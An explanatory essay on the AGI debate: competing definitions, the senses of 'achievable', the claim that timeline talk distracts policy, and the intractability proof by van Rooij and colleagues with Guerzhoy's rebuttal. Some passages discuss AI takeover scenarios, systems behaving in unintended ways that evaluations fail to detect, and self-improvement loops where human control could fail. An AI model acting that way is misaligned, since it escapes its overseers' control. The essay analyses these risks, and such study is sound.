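# Whether AGI Is Possible and When It Will Arrive: The Critique That AGI Timelines Distract Policy

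## What is disputed: whether AGI is possible, when it would come, and what policy assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces the phrase to 1997, when Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used it in a paper for a nanotechnology conference, but few people noticed. In the early 2000s the AI researcher Shane Legg independently came up with the same term for a book colleagues were writing, and in 2010 he put it on the front page of the first business plan of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, made AGI its mission in 2015.

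Most public argument about AGI concerns when it will arrive and what dangers it will bring. Some critics say people argue over whether AGI will come in 2028 or 2050 without first asking whether anyone can build it at all, and that each new date makes that question sound settled. They also say that ministers and legislators plan around these dates and give less time to what AI is already doing.

One statement that critics object to came from Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, in a speech on 20 May 2025 arguing for a more flexible European Union budget. When the EU negotiated its current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050"; the Commission now expected this "already next year" (text published by EACCNY, a European-American chamber of commerce in New York). In November more than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement,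 according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. They accused her of promoting "AI hype" from technology companies and urged her to seek impartial evidence. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, soon put the number of signatories above 200.

Von der Leyen never used the term AGI. Her case for flexibility rested only on the point that technology changes faster than budget planners can foresee, so it did not depend on when AGI would arrive. The episode is good evidence that forecasts from the AI industry reach the top of government, but not that they change what governments do.

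### What would count as AGI

Whether von der Leyen was wrong depends in part on what "approach human reasoning" means, and the phrase sets no threshold. Researchers haven't agreed on a threshold for AGI either, and several competing definitions measure quite different things.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard, because the system has to act largely on its own and do most paid work better than people with training and experience in each job.

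The charter's wording is hard to use in a contract, but OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once it did. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given to investors, that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Under new terms from April 2026, described in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reasonably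 infers from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines AGI in a third way, without reference to money, as AI that matches or exceeds people across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". Two research teams have tried to make this kind of standard measurable. As Kahn reports, Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 to test systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition. To count as AGI, a system would have to match the median adult in all ten. An earlier team, led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, used a "well-educated adult" as the benchmark. GPT-5, the OpenAI model of August 2025, scored 57% on that team's test.

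A system can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. The systems in this table are imaginary, and the middle column uses the test as The Information reported it.

| Imagined system | OpenAI's charter: beats people at most paid work | Contract test: able to earn about $100 billion | METR: matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that designs medicines, earns $100 billion and can do nothing else | Fails | Passes | Fails |
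| A free model as good as an ordinary adult at every mental task | Fails, because trained workers do better at their own jobs | Doubtful, with no revenue | Passes |
| An agent that outdoes professionals in most jobs but trails ordinary adults in several mental faculties | Passes | Depends on what rivals charge | Fails |

Because definitions of AGI differ, a forecast of AGI "by 2028" can be right under one definition and wrong under another. Two forecasters who give different years may even agree about everything AI will be able to do in each year.

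### Four senses of "achievable"

"Can AGI be built?" is just as ambiguous, and people who answer no may be denying quite different things.

Some critics argue that AGI is impossible in principle because something in mathematics or the nature of mind rules out a machine with general intelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, took the opposite view in 1956, when he wrote that human beings "are instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". If so, nothing in principle prevents engineers from building another machine that does what a brain does. Those who disagree are mostly philosophers, with a few mathematicians and physicists, who hold that human thought is something other than computation.

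Others, including some cognitive scientists and theorists of computation, accept that a machine with human-level intelligence is possible in principle but suspect that finding or training one might take more computing power, data or time than anyone could supply. Similarly, a computer could in principle play perfect chess by working through every possible game, but there are too many games for any computer to finish.

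A third group doubts present methods, chiefly large language models that improve as companies add computing power and data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of this approach, argued in an October 2025 lecture, reported by R&D World, that the steady gains from scaling were an observed trend that could run out, as Moore's Law did for computer chips. Marcus took the disappointing reception of GPT-5 as a sign that this was happening. Marcus also argued that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, while a language model does only one of the things a mind does, and that the remedy is to combine several kinds of system. Much stronger models have appeared since the lecture, which weakens the point about scaling. The point about the mind's parts does not depend on GPT-5, and someone who accepts it can still think AGI is possible by another route.

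Marcus and the optimists disagree less on this point than they seem to. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in April 2026 that AI still lacked continuous learning, dependable memory and consistent reasoning. He said researchers would have to solve these problems before reaching AGI, though he expects them to do so soon.

The last sense of "achievable" concerns how AGI is defined. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI "a vague signifier" and say that companies and enthusiasts define it to suit themselves. On this view, nobody can judge whether AGI is feasible because the term has no settled meaning. Kahn notes that some computer scientists avoid the term for the same reason. The vagueness makes it hard to predict when AGI will arrive, but it is less of a problem when asking whether AGI is possible at all, since a vague term can still have clear cases. A man with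 no hair is bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Similarly, a machine that did every kind of work and every mental task better than every person would be AGI by both the charter's definition and METR's, wherever their boundaries lie.

These senses of "possible" are linked. If present methods can produce AGI, then AGI is affordable, and if it is affordable, it is possible in principle. The reverse does not follow. Showing that language models will never become AGI does not rule out other kinds of machine, and the fact that a thinking machine would break no law of nature is no reason to expect one by 2030. Much of the dispute comes from people defending one sense against an attack on another.

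### Three claims inside the critique

The critique joins three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- Claim A: whether AGI can be built is an open question.
- Claim B: people who discuss dates skip that question.
- Claim C: the skipping changes what governments attend to and do.

Proofs of impossibility, surveys of researchers and the record of AI systems are all relevant to claim A, though the answer may depend on what "achievable" means.

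Claim B is about how people talk and forecast, and Fisher and Severini argue it on conceptual grounds. Some of the industry's language fits the claim. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that the company was "basically 70 to 80% there". In August its head of research, Mark Chen, estimated that it had come about 80% of the way, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that it would have a system he would call AGI before the year ended. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), which reports both August statements, points out that no scale exists for measuring such a percentage. Anyone who gives one also assumes that the current path leads to AGI. OpenAI's charter contains a similar assumption, since its statement that the "timeline to AGI remains uncertain" expresses doubt only about when AGI will arrive.

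But the same charter has a counterexample. OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Anyone who estimates that chance has to allow for failure, and so has to think about feasibility. So Claim B holds for some ways of giving a date but not others.

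Claim C needs evidence about causes, which is harder to get. Hanna and Bender write that promises of AGI help to motivate both Stargate, an American programme of investment in AI infrastructure, and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 as part of a funding bill. At the press conference that launched Stargate, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank did say that AGI was coming "very, very soon". But investors may also want data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, and legislators may dislike state regulation whatever they think of AGI.

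There is better evidence that some forecasters want to influence policy. In October 2026 Hassabis said that AGI could arrive within two to three years, having put it at five to ten years in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* adds that Hassabis has acknowledged that some of this urgency is meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His acknowledgement is evidence of his aims, but it doesn't show whether governments acted differently as a result.

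Claims A and C can each be true without the other. Suppose A is false because AGI is plainly feasible, and it arrives in 2029. If a parliament had shelved a bill on biased hiring software in 2027 because its members were preoccupied with AGI, C would still be true, and the accurate forecast would not have helped the applicants the software rejected. Now suppose A is true and nobody knows whether AGI can be built. If ministers quoted AGI dates in their speeches but passed the laws they would have passed anyway, C would be false.

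Once someone has shown that AGI timelines changed policy, whether the change was a mistake depends partly on whether AGI is possible and how soon it could arrive. A distraction is something that gets more attention than it deserves. A legislature that sets other business aside to prepare for AGI may be acting sensibly if AGI is near, but it is wasting its time if nobody can build AGI. Critics and forecasters can therefore agree on what governments did and still disagree about whether it was a mistake.

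### The claim that AGI is already here

As of December 2026, some people also challenge the question of whether AGI is possible, because they think it has already arrived. They point to AI agents that work in teams on research-level mathematics and carry out long software projects. These agents still struggle with some things that most people find easy.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the best-known statement of this kind in March 2026, when he told Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*). Fridman had proposed what he called a "ridiculous definition perhaps", an AI able to do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang's answer relied on Fridman not having said that the company must last. An agent, he suggested, might make a little app that a few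 billion people each paid 50 cents to use before it went out of business. He put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at "zero percent". He was therefore claiming that AI might produce a brief commercial hit, not that it could do his job.

The Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a far more careful case that it does. The four scholars, all at the University of California San Diego, take general intelligence to mean strong performance in many domains. Johnson, writing for the university, also sets out their argument. They grade the evidence in three tiers, much as people judge one another. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery,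 which very few humans achieve. They argue that leading language models already meet the first two. In their view, a machine, like a person, does not need to be perfect, have a body or master every subject to count as intelligent.

Chen and colleagues disagree with the DeepMind and Hendrycks teams largely over which abilities AGI requires. They regard autonomy as irrelevant to intelligence, whereas OpenAI's charter includes it in its definition of AGI. Chen and colleagues also think it unfair to require instant learning, while the DeepMind researchers count learning among the ten faculties in which a machine must equal the median adult. People using these different criteria could therefore watch the same model do the same tasks and disagree about whether it is AGI.

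If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI already exists, claim A is false in every sense, because AGI is possible and present methods can build it. Forecasters would also be predicting something that has already happened. But this holds only under Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI. The system that OpenAI described in 2018, which works on its own and outperforms people at most paid work, is a further step. A government worried about jobs has more reason to ask about that system than about the one described in Nature.

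## The conceptual argument: discussion of dates skips a prior question

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two researchers in Georgetown University's Department of Government, is the fullest scholarly version of claim B. Its prior question is wider than whether anyone can build AGI. Its account begins in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards global governance of AI in direct response, and spoke as though the experts agreed.

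Fisher and Severini write that the visible dispute among experts is whether AGI would be a threat or a blessing, but that experts also disagree about whether AI is heading towards an AGI that transforms society at all. They call the second question "analytically prior" to the first, and say that public debate routinely drops it because extinction gets more attention. The second question covers more than feasibility, since a person can think AGI is buildable and still expect it to change society slowly.

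### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini sort the participants into two camps. Transformationalists believe that AGI is on the horizon and will remake society. Strong transformationalists think this is inevitable. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argued in 1983 that runaway technological change was more certain than how it would come about. In 1993 he listed three mechanisms behind it: accelerating progress, machines that design better machines, and competition to get there first. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, accepts that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but holds that each successor climbs more steeply, so total growth stays exponential. Weak transformationalists think the change is only likely. Fisher and Severini's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that it depended on present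 trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible.

Sceptics also come in two kinds. Weak sceptics make long-range forecasts too, but with different curves. The best known is Theodore Modis, who holds that the growth of anything subject to competition eventually levels off. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think long-range forecasts of technology mean little. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited an estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years for a similar reason.

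Neither kind of curve has a good record. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%, but by the time Fisher and Severini wrote, the American figure was around 92% and still rising.

They trace the dispute to three questions:

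- Is intelligence possible outside biology, and could people recognise it?
- Over what span of time does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will technological progress accelerate, continue steadily or stall?

Fisher and Severini say that science cannot prove an answer to any of these. They add that anyone who expects AGI soon must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that history will follow its past pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They consider this burden formidable but not impossible.

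This fairly describes what Kurzweil has to defend, but most forecasters need to defend much less. They do not need people to recognize a machine as intelligent, because it could do most paid work before anyone agreed to call it that. They do not need exponential growth either, because steady progress also closes a finite gap, only later. Someone who extends a five-year trend by three years needs no theory of history, only a reason to think the trend will continue for those three years.

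### Whether "when" presupposes "whether"

In ordinary language, asking when something will happen presupposes that it will, as in "When will the strike end?" Similarly, an unqualified answer such as "AGI will arrive in 2028" implies that AGI is possible. A speaker who gives such an answer has either settled whether AGI is possible or skipped the question.

A forecast given as a probability, like the better-than-even chance in OpenAI's charter, leaves open the possibility that AGI will arrive later or never. A later section covers how forecasting models handle this. Bostrom's two conditions show that some of the people most worried about AGI did question whether it is feasible. Claim B is therefore much stronger against strong transformationalists than against weak ones.

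Evidence about whether AGI is possible can also come from estimating when it will arrive, even though the first question is logically prior. A researcher who lists the steps from current systems to AGI and estimates the time for each is arguing about feasibility as much as dates, because the estimate fails if any step is impossible. People seldom settle whether something can be built before they estimate how long it would take, since both answers depend on the same obstacles.

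A similar point applies to the claim that "will it transform society?" comes before "would that be good or bad?" Risk planners multiply the probability of an event by the loss it would cause. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening this year and would cost £10 billion, the expected loss is £100 million, and engineers can work out the cost before they agree on the chance. If either number is zero, the product is zero, so neither has to come first. Fisher and Severini can, however, fairly object to a speech that describes the loss and leaves out the probability, since listeners may then assume that the event is close to certain.

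### Three worlds, and a belief that feeds itself

Fisher and Severini offer a simple model for the third question, in which progress depends on innovations and is slowed by bottlenecks. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations (B > I), progress stagnates and each new idea is harder to produce than the last. If the two grow at the same rate (B = I), progress is steady. If innovations grow faster (B < I), each one makes the next easier to produce and growth accelerates out of control, which they call the singularity world.

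Their evidence against the singularity world comes from economics, including a 2020 estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, a country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the same flow of new ideas. A self-improving AI might supply that effort, so the model leaves the outcome open.

Fisher and Severini treat the choice between these worlds as largely a matter of outlook, but part of it is now measurable. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam warns that the data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Still, better data could show that the estimate is wrong, but could not do the same for a temperament or a philosophy of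 history.

Other measurements are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned in 2026 against inferring an intelligence explosion from a chart of how much work Anthropic delegates to AI. Delegating tasks does not automate a whole process, and automating a process does not guarantee faster progress. Anthropic itself writes that recursive self-improvement has not happened yet and "is not inevitable", so on this point, at least, the company does not hold the strong transformationalist view.

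Fisher and Severini's argument ends with competition. Companies and states that think AGI is inevitable spend more to get it first, and their spending brings it closer. If AGI ever does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Investors are funding this belief. Richard Socher's start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

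However, a race to build AGI can hasten it only if people are able to build it. If AGI is impossible, or costs more than anyone can pay, the race produces waste and perhaps some useful by-products. A critic therefore cannot consistently warn that belief in AGI may bring it about and also claim that it is impossible.

### Generality, human motives and unlimited power

Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech makes a bolder attack in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a *Journal of Cyber Policy* article whose subtitle calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), from the Internet Governance Project, the research group Mueller directs, announced a first version in May 2024. Companies had not yet released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

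Mueller finds three fallacies in scenarios in which AGI wipes out humanity. The first is unlimited generality, the idea that a machine could have an all-purpose intelligence for any task. The second is anthropomorphism, crediting machines with human motives and a will of their own. The third is omnipotence, the assumption that a clever enough machine could take control of the physical world and its institutions.

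A story in which a machine decides to destroy humanity and succeeds needs all three, so refuting any one of them is enough to refute it. AGI does not need all three, because a machine could match people across most intellectual tasks without having goals or controlling anything. Only the charge about generality bears on whether AGI can be built, and it applies to unlimited generality, which people lack and the usual definitions of AGI do not require.

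Mueller supports the charge with an argument about learning. A machine improves by comparing its results with some measure of success. A chess program can teach itself by playing against itself because the rules determine who won. A system meant to train itself without limit, towards competence at everything, would have no such measure, because nobody can define success across all possible tasks. It would therefore have no criterion for distinguishing improvement from mere change.

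Later systems have challenged this premise the most. Developers trained them on large collections of tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and code that has to pass tests, and the systems became useful far beyond those tasks. The breadth that Chen and colleagues cite as evidence of general intelligence came from many partial criteria, together with a great deal of human text. This is not open-ended self-training, but it shows that the lack of a universal criterion does not imply a lack of general ability.

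Mueller's point holds up better in research, where nobody can grade an idea on the day it appears. Narayanan similarly observes that in AI-led science, gains in output are obvious at once but real progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so research groups can end up optimising the wrong thing. He also expects people to keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task, however much of the rest AI takes over. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author at Princeton, list an essay from August 2026 that reports early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan allows that agents may overcome such limits soon. The missing criterion is therefore a reason to doubt that machines will improve themselves without people, but only a weak reason to doubt AGI.

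The charge of anthropomorphism is sound as a warning about language, but it is less reassuring than it seems. A system trained on a faulty measure of success can do harm by pursuing that measure, without any human motive. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published by Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on this with forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. All of them expected AI systems to keep behaving in ways their makers did not intend, often without evaluations detecting it.

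The omnipotence charge has held up best. How much a machine can do to the world depends on what people connect it to. The joint essay's signatories agree that AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres and nuclear weapons. But people and companies may hand over such control voluntarily, in which case the machine would not have to seize it.

Mueller's subtitle also contains two charges about governance, distortion and distraction. Distortion means that lawmakers write rules for the wrong problem, for example by treating every large model as a possible cause of extinction. Distraction means that they neglect other problems because AGI has used up their time. Either can happen without the other, since a parliament could write distorted rules with time to spare, or neglect other business without passing any rule on AGI. Both charges depend on AGI being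 an "illusion". If AGI is feasible, a critic has to argue about the content of the rules to show distortion.

### AGI as a research goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) sets aside feasibility and asks whether AGI is a good goal for a field. The paper doesn't define AGI because its 16 authors think disagreement over the definition is part of the problem. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse.

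The illusion of consensus arises when people use a shared term in a way that suggests they agree about goals when they do not. The word "AGI" is so familiar from the press, research papers and marketing that readers suppose researchers know what they are trying to build, and nobody has to defend one goal against another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to disagreement only when it is hidden. Scholars argue openly about what privacy and fairness mean, and the argument helps those ideas adapt to new circumstances. The gap between OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft illustrates the problem of hidden disagreement.

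A goal lottery happens when incentives, circumstances or luck lead a field to adopt a goal that lacks enough scientific, engineering or social merit. The name follows the "hardware lottery", a term for how deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips that happened to suit it were widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a goal lottery in the race for top benchmark scores, which bring researchers money and reputation but are a poor guide to how a model performs in real use. They see another in OpenAI's definition of AGI, which stresses economic value.

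They also point out that the field neglected deep learning for decades, for reasons that turned out to be misguided, while industry invested in expert systems, which apply hand-written rules. This is a good argument for spreading money over many approaches, as they recommend, but a weak one against AGI as a goal. Most experts of the time misjudged what would work, and today's sceptics could be making a similar mistake. Deep learning is also their example of an approach that won partly through luck with hardware, yet it deserved to win.

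The other four traps are these:

- Supercharging bad science: vague aims make experiments hard to refute.
- Presuming value-neutrality: people present social choices as technical ones.
- Generality debt: developers use a tool's flexibility as an excuse to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized exclusion: affected communities and other disciplines have no part in setting goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues respond to the objection that better definitions would solve these problems. They concede that some definitions avoid some traps, and that they cannot rule out one that avoids them all. They make two main replies. People like AGI as a goal because it would give the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and the word now creates hype however carefully a researcher defines it. The reply about hype is plausible, but it is a claim about how people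 react to a word, and they offer no experiment to test it.

Someone could accept all six traps and still expect AGI by 2030. *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent*, written by one of the paper's co-authors for Tech Policy Press, extends the argument from research to policy. It argues that AGI "distracts from better-defined goals" that researchers and policymakers could reach in the near term. Vagueness may explain why AGI attracts hype, but showing that policymakers dropped a better goal because of it requires separate evidence.

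### What follows from a vague term

Some critics go further and treat the lack of a definition as a reason to think there is nothing to build. Mueller (2024), quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, calls AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more formally that "human-level intelligence" does not identify a mathematical property, because people differ enormously and there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way to combine scores and no fixed budget of time and resources.

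All of that is true, but a vague term can have clear cases, as "bald" does. Once a researcher fixes the tasks, the comparison group and the budget, testing a machine gives a definite result.

The vagueness of "AGI" also undermines the sceptic's conclusion. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that anyone who denies that AGI is possible already assumes some definition of it. If the term had no meaning, "AGI is impossible" would be as meaningless as "AGI will arrive in 2028".

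A more careful critic could answer that every precise definition of AGI describes either something unremarkable or something no machine could do. The charter's definition looks like a counterexample, because a system that outperformed people at most paid work would be remarkable, and nothing in the wording rules it out. Critics would need a further argument that such a system cannot exist, and the next section covers formal proofs meant to show this.

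Predicted dates for AGI remain vague because forecasters use competing definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called contested concepts, which rival groups use while knowing that the others mean something different. In 2023, for example, a research team said it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model had done but argued over whether it counted.

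Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explained in 2026 why this has become worse. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. A rough idea of AGI was enough when all AI was narrow and far from any of the definitions. Now the best systems surpass some definitions and fall well short of others. Their abilities are also uneven, so the definitions may be met many years apart. Toner suggests naming the milestone that matters in each case, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that could get its energy and chips without people. Each milestone has its own feasibility question and timeline, and someone can think one is likely and another impossible.

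Policymakers can act without a settled definition of AGI, as long as they say which system or harm a given rule covers. *The wicked nature of AGI* (2025) treats the missing definition as typical of a "wicked problem", a planners' term for a social problem that nobody can state once and for all. Governments legislate on poverty, for example, without an agreed definition of it.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

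In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that definitions of AGI conflict but think focusing on this misses the point. If AGI were as momentous as people expect, they ask, shouldn't it be obvious when someone has built it? They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, which had a goal everyone could observe, an explosion, and immediate effects on the war. They expect AGI to have neither. In their view, no threshold of ability has special significance, and the effects will depend on what people do afterwards.

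Their main reason is diffusion, the slow spread of a technology through an economy. Companies have to build products, train staff and reorganise work, and legislators have to adjust the law. This took decades for electricity and computing. They also separate capability, how well a system solves tasks, from power, what its surroundings allow it to change. A model may have the knowledge to run a medical experiment on people, but it cannot run one unless people let it. They therefore call it a category error to test a system in a laboratory to see whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, since the answer also depends on the state of the world.

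This argument doesn't imply that AGI is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it "isn't crazy" to call o3, an OpenAI model of that spring, AGI, and that a much more competent version might well meet some definitions while failing badly at many real tasks. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says "we're not AI skeptics". In their view, a company's announcement of AGI would not help a government decide what to do next. They oppose a "Manhattan Project for AGI" because nobody could know when it had succeeded. They also doubt the value of American controls on chip exports, which might widen the lead over China by a few months, because a lead that short matters little if the benefits take decades to spread.

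The best reply is that a sufficiently demanding version of AGI would be a milestone, and Narayanan and Kapoor have largely accepted this reply. The Asterisk essay defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. When a machine automates one task, people usually move to another, but strong AGI would be better than they are at making that move too. All the signatories agree that if somebody developed and deployed it within ten years, the world would not be "normal" at all. Narayanan and Kapoor add that they do not expect it to come out of a laboratory, because they think building it would require long feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace.

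Recursive self-improvement is the other exception. In their May 2025 essay, they admit they could be wrong about it and call for early warning systems. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan defends their framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. His note on the Anthropic chart also argues that a fully closed loop, in which AI develops AI without people, is where human control could fail and is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or limits on computing power. Such a loop is effectively a milestone, and it is more precisely defined than AGI.

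So the disagreement about dates returns in a narrower form. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years and produce systems that make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. If that happened, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and the case against export controls would weaken. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) doubts that even this narrower question is the right one to argue about. He had already written that AI was improving so fast that it would look "godlike" by 2040 whether or not an explosion occurred. A government that agreed would have to prepare for very capable AI either way, and the date of the explosion would affect how long it had to do so.

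## Theoretical arguments that AGI cannot be built, and the replies

Noah Smith's point that governments must prepare for very capable AI either way rests on the assumption that people can build it. Several scholars and engineers argue on theoretical grounds that AGI cannot be built. In the best-known formal argument, from cognitive science, a machine could think like a person, but finding the right program would take more resources than anyone could have. Some philosophers and biologists argue that the nature of minds and living things rules out AGI, and an AI engineer argues that the physics of computer chips does.

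### A proof about the cost of learning

The formal argument is a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so at least one program that behaves as people do must exist. They then ask whether an engineer could find such a program by machine learning.

They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who works in better conditions than any real company. Ingenia can draw perfect samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method that exists or ever will. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of limited size that picks suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance:

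Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A is the program, and s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours people might show in s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n, such as 1/n².

The required accuracy is very low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours suit the situation, so that guessing works 1% of the time. If situations take n = 100 bits to describe and the margin over guessing is 1/n², the program has to be right only 1.01% of the time. Ingenia doesn't even have to find such a program on every attempt.

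The theorem is that this task is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 10, a method that takes n³ steps needs 1,000 steps and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 1,024. When n is 100, the first needs a million steps and the second needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

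Van Rooij and colleagues prove the theorem by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to Ingenia's problem would also solve a problem that theorists already knew to be hard. They use one called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true: either a small, efficient program gets every label right, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. The proof runs as follows:

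1. Suppose that a fast learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours.
3. Run M many times on samples, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, enough runs of M will almost certainly produce a program that does better than chance, and if none exists, no run will. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts the known result, so M cannot exist.

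That known result, from the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara in 2022, is conditional. Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Because M may make random choices, the proof depends on the assumption that fast randomised methods cannot solve everything in NP, written NP ⊄ BPP. Nearly all theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

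Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI made in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human but will go wrong in exponentially many situations, however much its makers improve it. They apply this to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception as well as to whole minds. They also argue that the claim that AGI is inevitable requires a tractable way of finding it, which the theorem rules out.

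Public accounts of the theorem have varied. Computable, a Dutch-language technology news site, reported that there would never be enough computing power and that van Rooij called human-level AGI "impossible", although the paper says it is possible in principle. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, had earlier included the qualifier that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

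### Where the proof fails

The most detailed rebuttal is *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), by Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto. He traces the error to a symbol with two meanings. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce 𝒟 as the way people behave in various situations, but their proof uses it for any pattern of data that a computer can generate efficiently. Step 2 above therefore feeds M strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people, and M could fail on those and still learn human behaviour.

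The proof holds if 𝒟 can be anything, but it then shows only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It does not apply when 𝒟 is human behaviour, which is the interesting case.

Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels on the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which a neural network did in 2012. It would also imply that no machine can feasibly learn to tell dark images from bright ones, a task that requires only averaging each image's brightness.

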